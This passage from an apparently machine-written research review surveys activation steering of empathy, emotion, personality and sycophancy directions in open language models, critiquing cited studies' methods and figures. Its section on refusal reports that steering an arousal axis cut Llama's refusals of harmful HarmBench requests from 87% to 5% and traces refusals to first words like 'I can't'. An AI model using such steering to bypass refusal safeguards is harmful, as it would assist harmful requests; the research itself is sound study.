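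Jisun acknowledges that the study did not test localised interventions, which change only selected parts of the network, as Chebrolu and colleagues' method does. This seriously limits the Emotional Reactions result. Jisun chose layers by how well they separated the examples and tried at most two for each direction. In Llama, steering at the layer chosen using the surface control had no effect, but steering five layers later did. Chebrolu and colleagues argue that no single place in the network suits every task. Searching for the best place to steer might well produce larger gains than Jisun found.

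The concession matters less for Interpretations. Even if a vector were added in exactly the right place, Jisun's instruments might not detect its effect.

However, Ha and colleagues' results suggest that such a classifier can detect the effect of steering if the effect is large enough. When they added an Interpretations vector at layer 15 of Llama, their EPITOME classifier's score rose substantially. Jisun also tried layer 15 of Llama but found no reliable gain, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the difference. The two studies used different examples, prompts and steering strengths, any of which might explain it.

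## Three overlapping directions for supportive empathy, and the effect of personas

Jisun steered two of EPITOME's three parts and could measure only one of them well. Ha and colleagues steered all three, including Explorations, the part human experts agree on most. They asked whether they could steer one part without changing the others, and concluded that the directions are only partly separable. However, a control in their appendix suggests that much of the overlap comes from the choice of examples.

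### Three vectors from one set of replies

For each part, Ha and colleagues took 100 high-scoring and 100 low-scoring replies from EPITOME's Reddit data, after filtering out short posts and posts about self-harm. They gave the model each post with its human reply, as though the model had written the reply, and recorded the activation at the reply's last token. The difference between the two groups' mean activations gave one vector per part. They did this for the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B.

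A hundred replies per side is a lot for this field. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 50 behaviours, builds each vector from five positive and five negative prompts. But Sharma and colleagues' Reddit data contain only 148 replies with a 2 for Emotional Reactions. If "high" means a 2, any two samples of 100 must share at least 52 replies. When Ha and colleagues rebuilt the Llama vectors with three random seeds, the gains in Emotional Reactions were 0.080, 0.100 and 0.105. Their closeness is less reassuring because the three vectors would come largely from the same replies. Interpretations has 1,321 strong examples, and its gains varied more, from 0.32 to 0.48.

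### Settling on layer 15

To choose a layer, Ha and colleagues added each vector at every fourth layer from 3 to 31 and scored replies to 200 posts with an EPITOME classifier. They multiplied the raw difference of means by α = −1, 1 and 2. At layer 3, even α = 2 raised Emotional Reactions by only 0.02 to 0.06 points, although Chebrolu and colleagues had steered politeness at layer 4. Steering at the last layer was unstable. In Mistral, both adding and subtracting the Emotional Reactions vector there cut the score from 1.03 to almost zero, which suggests that the text had become incoherent.

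Layer 15 worked in all three models, but it wasn't the best layer for every part of empathy. At α = 2, Explorations in Llama rose from 1.08 at layer 15 to 1.71 at layer 19, and Interpretations in Qwen rose from 0.63 to 1.22. Using one layer throughout therefore understates the effect these vectors can have.

The choice of layer also affects how the vectors interfere. *ORBIT* (2026), which steers several attributes at once, finds that two attribute vectors can be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another. Cosines measured at layer 15 may therefore not hold at other layers.

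### Gains on the intended part

These are the classifier's average scores at layer 15, on EPITOME's scale from 0 to 2:

| Part steered | Model | Unsteered | Gain at α = 1 | Gain at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional Reactions | Llama | 0.86 | +0.08 | +0.07 |
| Emotional Reactions | Qwen | 1.14 | +0.10 | +0.23 |
| Emotional Reactions | Mistral | 1.03 | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| Interpretations | Llama | 0.46 | +0.32 | +1.08 |
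| Interpretations | Qwen | 0.16 | +0.16 | +0.47 |
| Interpretations | Mistral | 0.24 | +0.35 | +1.36 |
| Explorations | Llama | 0.15 | +0.57 | +0.93 |
| Explorations | Qwen | 0.32 | +0.12 | +0.35 |
| Explorations | Mistral | 0.02 | +0.05 | +0.68 |

Every vector raised the score it targeted in every model. The gains in Emotional Reactions were small, and making replies colder was easier than making them warmer. At α = −1, the score fell by 0.21 in Llama, 0.26 in Qwen and 0.29 in Mistral.

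The largest gain is also the most doubtful. At α = 2, the classifier's Interpretations score for Mistral rose by 1.36, which would mean that about 68 more replies per hundred contained a strong interpretation. But when Ha and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini score the replies, its ratings rose by only 0.15. The judge had already rated Mistral's unsteered replies close to the maximum, as it had Llama's. Its instructions help explain these high ratings, because a reply earns a 2 if it paraphrases the person's feelings or experiences, which chat models do routinely.

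*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) finds a similar ceiling for many traits. In one model, steering raised the average hyperbole score by 42 points but slightly lowered the score for respectfulness, which the model showed by default.

A ceiling could hide a real improvement from the judge, but it doesn't show that there was one. Ha and colleagues print one reply for which steering raised Mistral's Interpretations score from 0 to 2. The post describes lying on the grass on the way home and recommends time away from electronics. Mistral's steered reply agrees and adds that "we often forget to take a break and enjoy nature's calming effects". The reply is friendly but infers nothing about the person who wrote the post. In Kumar and colleagues' data, experts gave only a weak rating to the reply "Being alone is difficult", which at least restated the person's situation. If most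 of the gain consists of replies like Mistral's, the vector mainly adds agreeable generalisations.

The judge's reliability is also uncertain. Kumar and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, with worked examples in its prompt, agreed well with experts on Explorations (a weighted kappa of 0.76) and Emotional Reactions (0.64), but Ha and colleagues used GPT-5-mini and gave it only the scoring rules.

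A model can raise its Explorations score by adding a question, so they describe the result as control over the classifier's score and not as evidence of deeper exploratory reasoning.

They also found little damage to Llama's general language ability. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 8.04 to 8.58 with the Interpretations vector at α = 2, and to 10.13 with the Explorations vector. Perplexity here measures how well the steered model predicts encyclopaedia articles, so a model could score well and still write awkward replies to someone in distress.

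The Emotional Reactions vector also worked when Ha and colleagues applied it to 200 distressing situations from EmpatheticDialogues, a different collection of conversations. Adding the vector raised the score and subtracting it lowered the score in all three models. At α = 1, the score rose by about 0.30 in Qwen and 0.26 in Mistral, but by only 0.02 in Llama. This is consistent with context changing the size of a fixed vector's effect without reversing it, although an average over 200 situations can hide individual replies that moved the wrong way.

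### Losing warmth while gaining questions

Adding the Explorations vector to Llama at α = 1 raised Explorations by 0.57 but lowered Emotional Reactions by 0.225. This off-target effect is about 40% as large as the intended one.

One possible reason is that questions leave less room in a reply for sympathy. In their prompting experiment, Ha and colleagues told the models to "Reflect the seeker's situation, show understanding, and ask one open-ended follow-up question". Llama's Explorations score rose by 1.10, and its Emotional Reactions score didn't fall. Llama can therefore ask many more questions without becoming less warm, so its loss of warmth under steering probably comes from the vector. In Qwen, the same instruction lowered Emotional Reactions by 0.47 and cut the average reply from 127 tokens to 69, so the trade-off appears there even without steering.

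The same prompt also asked for understanding, but the Interpretations score barely changed in Llama and Qwen and rose by only 0.10 in Mistral. Either the models did not follow that half of the instruction, or the classifier failed to detect the understanding they expressed. The second explanation would fit the weaknesses Jisun found.

Ha and colleagues conclude that none of their prompts isolates one part of empathy. This holds across the three models, though one prompt came close in Llama. It asked the model to acknowledge the person's feelings "warmly and compassionately", and it raised Emotional Reactions by 0.45 while the other two scores fell by less than 0.1 each. Steering raised Llama's Emotional Reactions by at most 0.08 at any layer or strength tested. The comparison is rough because the prompted models received chat-formatted input and the steered models received plain text. Ha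 and colleagues offer the prompts only as a guide to scale.

### What a negative cosine implies

At layer 15, the cosine between the Interpretations and Explorations vectors lies between −0.45 and −0.53 in the three models. Adding α times the Explorations vector, v_E, therefore also moves the activation backwards along the Interpretations vector, by

α × |v_E| × cosine

where |v_E| is the length of v_E. Suppose both vectors have a length of 4 and their cosine is −0.5. With α = 1, the activation moves 4 units along the Explorations vector and 2 units backwards along the Interpretations vector. An experimenter could cancel the backward movement by also adding half of the Interpretations vector, but the total movement along the Explorations vector would then be 3 units instead of 4.

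Moving along a vector does not always change behaviour as expected, and one result from Ha and colleagues is an exception to their argument that the overlap between the vectors matches the off-target effects. In Llama, the Emotional Reactions and Interpretations vectors have a cosine of −0.28, so adding the first should lower the Interpretations score. But with the instruction "You are a person", adding the Emotional Reactions vector raised that score from 0.70 to 0.80, and subtracting it lowered the score to 0.61.

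*PERSONA* (2026), which steers personality traits, goes beyond cosines by intervening on several traits together.

### How the examples create overlap

The vectors could have negative cosines even if the model represented the parts of empathy independently. Under Sharma and colleagues' rules, a reply can score 2 on Interpretations by describing a similar experience, and people who share their own story may be less likely to ask a question. Replies with many questions would then contain fewer interpretations, and the difference of means would include that contrast.

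Suppose a model has two perpendicular directions of length 1, *e* for exploring and *i* for interpreting, and strong interpretations appear in 20% of the replies with high Explorations scores and 50% of those with low scores. The difference of means for Explorations is then *e* − 0.3*i*. If the examples for Interpretations have the same imbalance, their difference of means is *i* − 0.3*e*. The dot product of these two vectors is −0.6 and each has a squared length of 1.09, so their cosine is −0.55. An imbalance of 30 percentage points can therefore produce a cosine like those Ha and colleagues found.

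They tested this explanation in Llama by matching the examples. For each part, they chose high and low replies with identical combinations of scores on the other two parts, and compared the resulting vectors with vectors from unmatched replies:

| Measure in Llama | Unmatched | Matched |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, Emotional Reactions and Interpretations | −0.395 | −0.124 |
| Cosine, Explorations and Interpretations | −0.406 | −0.137 |
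| Explorations gain from its own vector | +0.68 | +0.61 |
| Emotional Reactions change from the Explorations vector | −0.12 | −0.05 |

Matching removed about two-thirds of each negative cosine and more than half of the off-target effect. The off-target effect fell by 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.135), which was barely statistically significant. The gain in Explorations was slightly smaller, but the difference was well within the range of chance.

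This may be the study's most useful result, because it suggests that experimenters can make steering more selective by choosing better examples. It comes from one model and one random seed, and Ha and colleagues didn't calculate confidence intervals for the cosines. Still, the loss of warmth was 39% of the gain in Explorations in the main experiment, 18% with the unmatched examples here and 8% with the matched ones. Because this ratio varies so much with the examples, it can't be a fixed property of how Llama represents empathy.

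*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) similarly attributes the difficulty of separating warmth from sycophancy partly to examples that showed both traits when they were meant to show only one.

### Why the cosines change sign

Ha and colleagues also tried to remove the overlap from the finished vectors. They residualised each vector against the other two, which means subtracting the part of it that can be built from them. What remains is perpendicular to both of the other original vectors. In Llama, the cosine between Interpretations and Explorations then changed from −0.45 to +0.45. (The paper's appendix gives −0.43 and +0.42.)

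Their explanation is that the procedure removes different shared components from each vector, and they treat the new cosines as a measure of the alignment that is left. But the change of sign follows from the procedure itself. Take two vectors *a* and *b* of length 1 with a cosine of *c*. Residualising each against the other gives

a′ = a − cb and b′ = b − ca

Their dot product is

a′ · b′ = c − c − c + c³ = −c(1 − c²)

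Each new vector has a squared length of 1 − c². Dividing the dot product by this gives a cosine of exactly −c. Any two vectors with a cosine of −0.45 therefore end up with a cosine of +0.45, whatever they represent.

With three vectors, the third one changes the size of the result. Let G be the three-by-three table of cosines between the original vectors, and let a′, b′ and d′ be the three residualised vectors. Each is perpendicular to two of the originals. If we rescale each one so that its dot product with its own original is 1, the dot products among the three are the entries of G⁻¹, the inverse of the table. Working out the inverse gives

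cos(a′, b′) = −(c_ab − c_ad × c_bd) / √((1 − c_ad²)(1 − c_bd²))

where c_ab is the original cosine between *a* and *b*, and so on. Without the leading minus sign, the right-hand side is the formula for a partial correlation, which measures how two quantities are related after allowing for a third. The new cosine is therefore minus the partial correlation.

The appendix figures agree with this formula. Llama's original cosines were −0.28 for Emotional Reactions with Interpretations and −0.43 for Explorations with Interpretations. If the cosine for Emotional Reactions with Explorations was 0.12, the formula gives new values of +0.25 and +0.42, which match those Ha and colleagues report. The new cosines follow entirely from the old ones, so they add no information about the model.

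The earlier example shows why residualising can be a poor fix for unbalanced examples. Removing from *e* − 0.3*i* its overlap with *i* − 0.3*e* leaves a vector in the direction *e* + 0.3*i*, which increases interpreting by the same proportion that the original vector reduced it. Matched examples would have recovered the pure exploring direction, *e*, because they would have contained no imbalance.

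### How much steering survives

Ha and colleagues rescaled the residualised vectors to their original lengths and steered Llama with them at α = 1. The gain in Explorations fell from 0.57 to 0.48 (84% of the original), and the gain in Interpretations fell from 0.32 to 0.16 (50%). The gain in Emotional Reactions rose from 0.08 to 0.105, but Ha and colleagues describe it as preserved, not improved, because the original gain was so small. They conclude that the components shared between the vectors contribute to steering.

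Some loss is expected simply because residualising changes each vector's direction. The residualised vector has a cosine with the original of about 0.86 for Interpretations and 0.89 for Explorations. If the gain depended only on how far the activation moved along the original vector, 86% and 89% of it would remain. The Explorations result is close to this. The Interpretations gain is 0.16 rather than the expected 0.27, but the confidence interval for a gain of this size from 200 posts extends about 0.15 in each direction, so the shortfall is weak evidence that the shared component is especially important.

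The surviving gain also doesn't show whether residualising made the vectors more selective, because a vector could keep 84% of its intended effect and all of its side effects.

Personality vectors have the same problem. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) forced all its trait vectors to be perpendicular and found that they steered much less effectively. Its explanation is that removing the shared components pushes the vectors away from activations the model normally produces. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) extracts a direction for the desired combination of traits instead of assuming that single-trait vectors can be added together. It then measures how much of that direction the single-trait vectors explain. An experimenter could do the same for empathy by building a vector from replies that both express sympathy and ask a question.

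### What persona prompts change

People can also change a model's empathy by giving it a persona. Ha and colleagues began each prompt with "You are a" followed by a persona. They compared ten personas with the neutral word "person", using 200 posts for each.

Some personas changed the scores in ways their names wouldn't predict. "Cynical person" lowered Emotional Reactions by 0.55 in Llama, 0.735 in Qwen and 0.385 in Mistral, as one might expect. But "empathetic person" raised Llama's Emotional Reactions by 0.175 while lowering its Interpretations by 0.25 and its Explorations by 0.11. "Psychotherapist" lowered Interpretations by 0.27 in Llama and raised them by 0.20 in Qwen. "Black person" raised Interpretations by 0.48 in Llama but hardly changed them in the other two models, so Ha and colleagues treat this as a peculiarity of Llama. They stress that such differences are properties of a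 model under their prompts, not of the groups the prompts name.

To find out whether personas act through the three empathy directions, they subtracted the layer-15 activation under "person" from the activation under each persona, for the same post. Averaging over the posts gave one shift, d, for each persona. They then calculated how much of its squared length lies in the space that the three vectors span:

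share = |part of d inside the space|² / |d|²

The average share across the personas was 2.6% in Llama, 3.1% in Qwen and 3.0% in Mistral. The share compares squared lengths, so at 3% the part of the shift inside the space is about 17% as long as the whole shift.

If the shift were equally likely to point anywhere in a space of 4,096 dimensions, three random directions would capture about 0.07% of it. The measured shares are about 36 to 41 times that. But activations are not spread evenly, so random directions are as weak a comparison here as in the ablation tests. Vectors for formality, length and topic might also capture 3%. Ha and colleagues accept that the random figure is only a guide to scale.

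The remaining 97% has some structure. After Ha and colleagues removed the three empathy directions, the five directions that best described the rest explained 27 to 30% of its variance. They don't know what these directions represent. A persona can change a reply's vocabulary, its topic and what the writer says about themselves, so it would be surprising if most of the shift concerned empathy.

It matters more whether the part of the shift that changes empathy runs along the empathy vectors. The evidence suggests that it doesn't, but is not conclusive. The personas changed the Emotional Reactions score by up to 0.74 points, but none changed the activations' cosine with the Emotional Reactions vector by more than 0.055. In Llama and Mistral, steering with that vector changed the score and the cosine together, though this is partly guaranteed because adding a vector at layer 15 moves that layer's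 activation along it. In Qwen, which had the largest change in score, the cosine responded weakly even to direct steering, so a small change under a persona is weak evidence.

The vectors may also be unsuited to this comparison, because Ha and colleagues built them from human replies that the models only read, but measured the persona shifts on replies that the models wrote. The directions from reading and from writing in Jisun's Interpretations were only weakly aligned. A causal test would remove the part of the "cynical person" shift that lies along the empathy vectors while the model writes. If the replies stayed just as cold, the persona would have to be working through something other than those vectors.

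*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that explicit personality cues in a prompt consistently override steering vectors. In Ha and colleagues' experiments, however, steering still had some effect when the prompt included a persona. In Llama, adding the Emotional Reactions vector at α = 1 raised the Emotional Reactions score from 1.14 to 1.26 for "person", from 1.11 to 1.28 for "white person" and from 1.03 to 1.08 for "Black person". The gap between "person" and "Black person" grew from 0.11 to 0.18, and Ha and colleagues advise against using a single vector to correct bias.

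The same vector raised the Interpretations score by about 0.1 for the personas "person" and "white person" but lowered it by 0.08 for "Black person". Differences this small could be due to chance with 200 posts each. If they held up in a larger experiment, they would mean that changing one word in the prompt can reverse a vector's side effect without reversing its intended effect.

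## Emotions and personality traits as combinations of directions

If empathy has no clean direction of its own, a model might still produce it by combining simpler ones. Researchers have looked for directions that represent judgements about events, the pleasantness and intensity of emotions, and personality traits. They can steer many of these, but there is little evidence that combining them makes a model treat people better.

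### Appraisals

According to appraisal theory in psychology, emotions arise from how people evaluate what happens to them. These evaluations, called appraisals, include how pleasant an event was, how sudden it was and who was responsible. Someone whose dog has run away may feel guilt if they left the gate open, but anger if a neighbour did. *Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models* (2023) uses 24 appraisals condensed from earlier research. The theory offers a possible answer to the worry about context, because even though no two situations are alike, a model could score each one on a couple of dozen appraisals and work out the emotion from those scores.

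*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do something like this. The study used 6,800 short first-hand accounts of emotional events. Each writer had chosen their emotion from 13 options and rated the event on 23 appraisals. Ten small chat models from five families read the accounts and named each writer's emotion in one word.

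Linear probes could read the emotion from the activation at the last token, and their accuracy levelled off around the middle of each network (layer 10 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B). To test whether the models use this information, Tak and colleagues replaced the activations from one account with those from an account of a different emotion. When they did this at the middle layers or later, the model usually named the emotion of the second account.

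For each appraisal, they also fitted a linear regression that predicts the rating from the activation, and took its weights as the appraisal's vector. These vectors overlap, so before steering with one of them they residualised it against the others, as Ha and colleagues did with their empathy vectors. Take two appraisal vectors of length 1, v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The steering vector for the first is

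z = v₁ − (v₁ · v₂)v₂ = (0.64, −0.48)

The dot product of z and v₂ is zero, so adding z raises the first probe's rating and leaves the second's unchanged. Residualising is a poor way to correct for unbalanced examples, but here it only has to keep the other probes' ratings constant, and it does so at the layer where the experimenter adds the vector. Later layers can still respond in other ways.

Adding these vectors at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B changed the emotions it named:

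| Change to the appraisal | Emotions named more often |
|---|---|
| Others more responsible | Anger |
| Others less responsible | Guilt |
| More pleasant | Joy, pride |
| Less pleasant | Sadness, guilt, anger |
| Less pleasant and others more responsible | Anger |

The results for single appraisals match the theory. The last row is a weak test of combination, because each of its two changes promotes anger on its own. A pleasant event for which others are responsible is a better test. The theory predicts joy without pride, since people feel proud of what they did themselves. But the paper's main text reports more pride and no further joy, while the caption to the results reports more joy. The main text also calls guilt pleasant and pride unpleasant at one point, so a wording error seems likely, but the most informative test of whether appraisals combine still has no clear result.

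Even a clear result would be about how a model infers people's emotions rather than how it treats them. Tak and colleagues used only accounts for which the model had already identified the writer's emotion correctly, at least 2,700 per model. Whenever steering changed the emotion the model named, it therefore made a correct answer wrong, for example by changing guilt to anger. This is good evidence that the added vectors affect the model's inference, though Tak and colleagues accept that appraisals may only be correlated with emotions inside the model. To show that steering can improve understanding, an experimenter would need to start with accounts the model misread and correct the emotion by correcting the appraisal.

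### Valence and arousal

Psychologists also describe emotions with two numbers, valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how activated the person is). Anger is unpleasant and high in arousal, while relief is pleasant and low in arousal. In James Russell's well-known 1980 model, emotions form a circle around these two axes.

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for valence and arousal axes in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They used the texts with only one emotion label from GoEmotions, a collection of 211,225 labeled text samples. For each of 27 emotions, they computed a vector, the difference in mean activations between texts with that emotion and neutral texts. They then asked the model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, from −1 to 1. They used principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions along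 which the 27 vectors differ most, and regression to find the weighted sum of these directions that best predicts each set of ratings. The axes are these two weighted sums, adjusted to be perpendicular to each other.

In Llama, the emotions' positions correlated at 0.97 with the valence ratings and 0.87 with the arousal ratings. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because they seem to come from the same 27 emotions that Sun and colleagues used to fit the axes, and a regression with several adjustable weights will fit 27 points fairly well by chance. In a harder test on 44,728 English words that people had rated, the best correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, so the arousal axis accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's ratings. Sun and colleagues point out that arousal depends on the situation, which a single word lacks. This explanation is reasonable,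 but it leaves some doubt about whether the axis measures arousal.

The circle is also uncertain, especially in Qwen3-14B. Sun and colleagues fitted a circle to the 27 emotions and divided their average distance from its centre by the standard deviation of those distances. A perfect ring would have an infinite score, while points scattered evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.8 when measured from its centre. Llama scored 4.08, Qwen3-8B 3.13 and Qwen3-14B 2.76, so the Qwen3-14B result is hardly evidence of a ring, though Llama's is better evidence.

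For steering, they added each axis at every layer and token while Llama answered 130 emotionally neutral prompts. A separate model rated the text from 1 to 5 on both qualities. At the highest strength (α = 0.45, where α multiplies an axis of length 1), the ratings changed as follows:

| Steering towards | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| More pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Less pleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
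| More aroused | Little change | +0.50 |
| Less aroused | Little change | −0.16 |

Sun and colleagues' conclusion that the axes control separable qualities holds only for the arousal axis. Steering towards pleasantness raised arousal almost as much as steering towards arousal did. They argue that this overlap comes from the meaning of the words, because people rate strongly pleasant or unpleasant language as more intense.

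This off-target effect could make comforting replies harder to produce. If the effects add up, full steering towards both pleasantness and low arousal would still raise arousal by 0.33 points. The reply would be cheerful and excited, when a distressed person may want a warm and calm one.

### Refusal and the first words of a reply

Steering along the same axes also changed how often the models refused requests. With arousal at its lowest setting, Llama refused 86% of the questions in XSTest, which sound dangerous but aren't, up from 8% without steering. With arousal at its highest, its refusals of harmful requests from HarmBench fell from 87% to 5%. However, between 29% and 71% of the outputs at these strengths were abnormal text. Milder steering produced less abnormal text but had a much smaller effect on refusals. At α = 0.10, refusals of harmful requests fell from 86.5% to 82.5%, and at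 −0.10 they rose to 90.0%.

The evidence from Qwen3-14B is better. Its refusal rate for harmful requests ranged from 67.0% to 95.5% under steering, with under 1% abnormal text. However, the steering strengths were about seven times those used on Llama. Random directions had almost no effect in Llama. Raising arousal also made Llama agree somewhat more often with users' political opinions. A developer who tried to make a supportive chatbot livelier could therefore make it more willing to help with something harmful.

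Sun and colleagues suggest an explanation that doesn't involve emotion, which they call lexical mediation. In their tests, 77% of Llama's refusals began with "I can't", while helpful replies often began with "Here" or "Yes". Refusal words lie towards the unpleasant, low-arousal side of the two axes, so steering directly changes how likely the model is to produce them. The rest of the reply then follows from its opening.

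To test this, Sun and colleagues chose 21 words typical of refusal or compliance and froze the models' scores for those words at the values they had for the first word of the reply. Refusals fell from 86.5% to 26.0%, while freezing 21 random words had no effect, so the chosen words clearly matter for refusing. But the results don't support the paper's further claim that freezing these words makes the steering effect collapse. Lowering arousal by 0.10 raised refusals by 3.5 points without freezing (from 86.5% to 90.0%) and by 18 points with it (from 26.0% to 44.0%). Steering may still have acted through the first word, since the frozen scores presumably came from the steered model, but another route is possible. Sun and colleagues do not claim that lexical mediation is the only mechanism.

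A vector for empathy could work the same way. If it mainly makes the model more likely to open with "I'm so sorry", the model may continue with a sympathetic reply without assessing the other person's situation any differently. An experimenter could test this by giving the steered and unsteered models the same first sentence and comparing only what follows.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

These experiments used open models with no more than about 14 billion parameters. In *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's flagship commercial models. According to Goldenberg's *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), the team found internal representations of 171 emotion concepts, including curiosity, frustration and desperation. These representations vary with how pleasant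 or unpleasant a conversation is, and they causally influence what Claude writes.

This extends the evidence for emotion directions beyond small open models. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, but Sun and colleagues note that the emotions in Claude form a circle similar to the one they found.

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", by which they don't mean that it feels anything. Goldenberg finds only partial support for the term. Neuroscientists have found that a human emotion doesn't have one uniform signature in the brain, whereas the representations in Claude are consistent and distinct. This consistency helps with steering, which relies on a fixed vector, but it also raises the question of what the vector represents. Adding a direction for desperation might make a model write about desperate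 people or act as a desperate person would. Both are causal influences on the output, but only the second is a change in conduct.

### Adding and subtracting traits

Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Agreeableness, which runs from self-interest to compassion, is the trait closest to empathy.

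In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced an automated way to find a trait's direction from only a description of the trait. A language model writes 40 questions, a guide for scoring the answers, and five pairs of instructions, each with one instruction that encourages the trait and one that suppresses it. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the persona vector is the difference between its mean activations for the two sets of answers. The remaining questions serve as a test. Developers can steer with the vector, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that they can also use it to monitor a trait or suppress one that further training has introduced.

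Because the model writes its own answers, the vector describes how it writes rather than how it reads other people's replies. This is an advantage over the empathy vectors of Jisun and of Ha and colleagues. But like Cadile's direction, the vector can include anything else that the two instructions change.

*PERSONA* applies this method to both ends of each Big Five trait. GPT-4.1-mini scored from 0 to 100 how strongly the steered model's answers expressed each end. Here α multiplies the raw difference of means.

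| Trait | α = −1 | Unsteered | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Outgoingness and nervousness responded strongly to steering, but compassion and self-interest, the two traits that concern other people, did not. Compassion had little room to rise, and the model showed little self-interest even at α = 2. *PERSONA* attributes this resistance to safety training. That may be only part of the reason, because developers presumably don't want careless models either, yet carelessness rose from 2.8 to 83.8 at α = 1.

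The experimenters then combined the vectors. GPT-4o turned the 44 items of a standard Big Five questionnaire into scenarios, and GPT-4.1-mini rated the steered model's responses to them. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high but lowered agreeableness. The second result is the best evidence among these studies that experimenters can combine social traits by adding and subtracting vectors, because a vector that merely made the model more agreeable and talkative in general could not produce it.

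The arithmetic is only approximate, though. *PERSONA* reports correlations above 0.9 between steering strength and most questionnaire scores, and presents them as confirmation of a linear relationship. But a clearly curved relationship can also produce a correlation this high. The nervousness scores in the table rise by 6 points, then 33, then 51, and still have a correlation of 0.95 with α. The vectors also overlap. The nervous and careless vectors have a positive cosine, perhaps because anxious people in written texts are often distracted. Making a model sound anxious may therefore make it sound careless too. *PERSONA* describes these side effects as predictable, but that helps only if the experimenter measures and corrects for them.

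### When probes and ablation fail

*The Steerable Self*, a 2026 study for the machine-learning conference ICML, compared three ways of using a trait direction in small Llama chat models. Adding the difference of means raised the judge's average scores by about 25% at the best layer and could shift behaviour towards either end of a trait. Steering with a probe's direction and removing the direction by ablation did not change behaviour reliably, even though all three methods had their best results at the same layers.

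Sheta's *Not Neurotic Enough!*, which appears to be another version of this work, reports that agreeableness and extraversion responded most reliably to steering, while neuroticism resisted it in both directions. In *PERSONA*, by contrast, nervousness rose from 13.0 to 96.8. The two studies used different models and may have used different questions, so it is too early to call neuroticism either easy or hard to steer.

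The failure of probe steering fits Park and colleagues' point that the vector that best measures a concept may not be the one that changes it. Tak and colleagues did steer successfully with vectors from regression probes, but their task was much simpler because the model only had to choose one emotion word straight after the changed activation. A personality has to last through a whole reply, and a probe direction that changes a single choice may not affect the thousands of later computations that produce the reply.

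The failure of ablation is harder to interpret. Ablation sets every activation to zero along the direction, so it can hardly both raise and lower a trait. If the model's activations usually lie above zero, ablation will lower the trait, and if they usually lie below, it will raise it. Sheta counts it against ablation that it doesn't do both, but this doesn't show that the model can do without the direction. Showing that would require a model that clearly expresses the trait to begin with.

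### From expression to conduct

A model can express a trait convincingly and treat people worse as a result. In one *PERSONA* example, Marcus, a food truck owner, is falling behind with his work when a local association invites him to its meetings. The unsteered model thanks the association's representative, explains that he is busy and says that he wants to join. The steered model sounds far more harassed, saying "I am just trying to keep my head above water." The scenario called for Marcus to be overwhelmed but respectful, so the steered reply is the better performance, though the representative might well prefer the unsteered one.

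This steering used several vectors at once. Before each reply, the model read the conversation and chose a strength from −2 to 2 for each trait, and the program then added the weighted sum of the vectors. Across 800 scenarios, the method won up to 91% of comparisons on how well replies expressed the traits, stayed in role and seemed authentic. These comparisons did not measure how the replies affected the other person. The model also judges the context when it chooses the strengths, before any vector is added. To find out what the vectors add, a fair comparison would give the unsteered model the same strengths in words ("be much more nervous and slightly less outgoing").

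The questionnaire results have a similar limitation. *PERSONA* used scenarios because language models' reports of their own personality often differ from how they behave. A compassionate answer to a scenario is closer to actual behavior than a claim to be compassionate, but the model loses nothing by giving it. The games in which models lost to distressed opponents would be a stricter test of the same vector.

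Emotional tone is an even poorer guide to conduct, because the right tone depends on the other person. "I feel really sad for you" gets the top score for Emotional Reactions in EPITOME, yet its valence is negative, so steering towards pleasantness would push the model away from it. Suppose a model's replies have an average valence of 4 when users share good news and 2.5 when they share bad news. Adding a fixed vector that increases valence by 0.5 raises these averages to 4.5 and 3. The model is more cheerful with everyone, but the gap between the averages is still 1.5, and that gap reflects how far its tone follows the user's feelings.

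To widen the gap, one would have to multiply instead of add:

h′ = h + k[(h − m) · u]u

Here u is the unit vector along the valence axis, m is the average activation over many conversations, and k sets the strength. Setting k = 1 doubles each activation's distance from the average along the axis, so happy replies become happier and sad ones sadder. A negative k would do the opposite, which might suit arousal, since someone who is panicking probably doesn't want a panicked reply. An experimenter could amplify valence while dampening arousal, then ask trained raters whether the replies to good and bad news had become more empathic.

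## Sycophancy, praise and warmth as separate or shared directions

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. Researchers can check part of it against facts, which they can't do with empathy. For example, a model is wrong if it agrees with a user that 18 − 12 = 5. On simple tasks, researchers have steered praise and agreement separately. It is less clear whether sycophantic agreement has its own direction, or whether anyone can make a model warmer without also making it agree too readily.

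### Two kinds of agreement and one of praise

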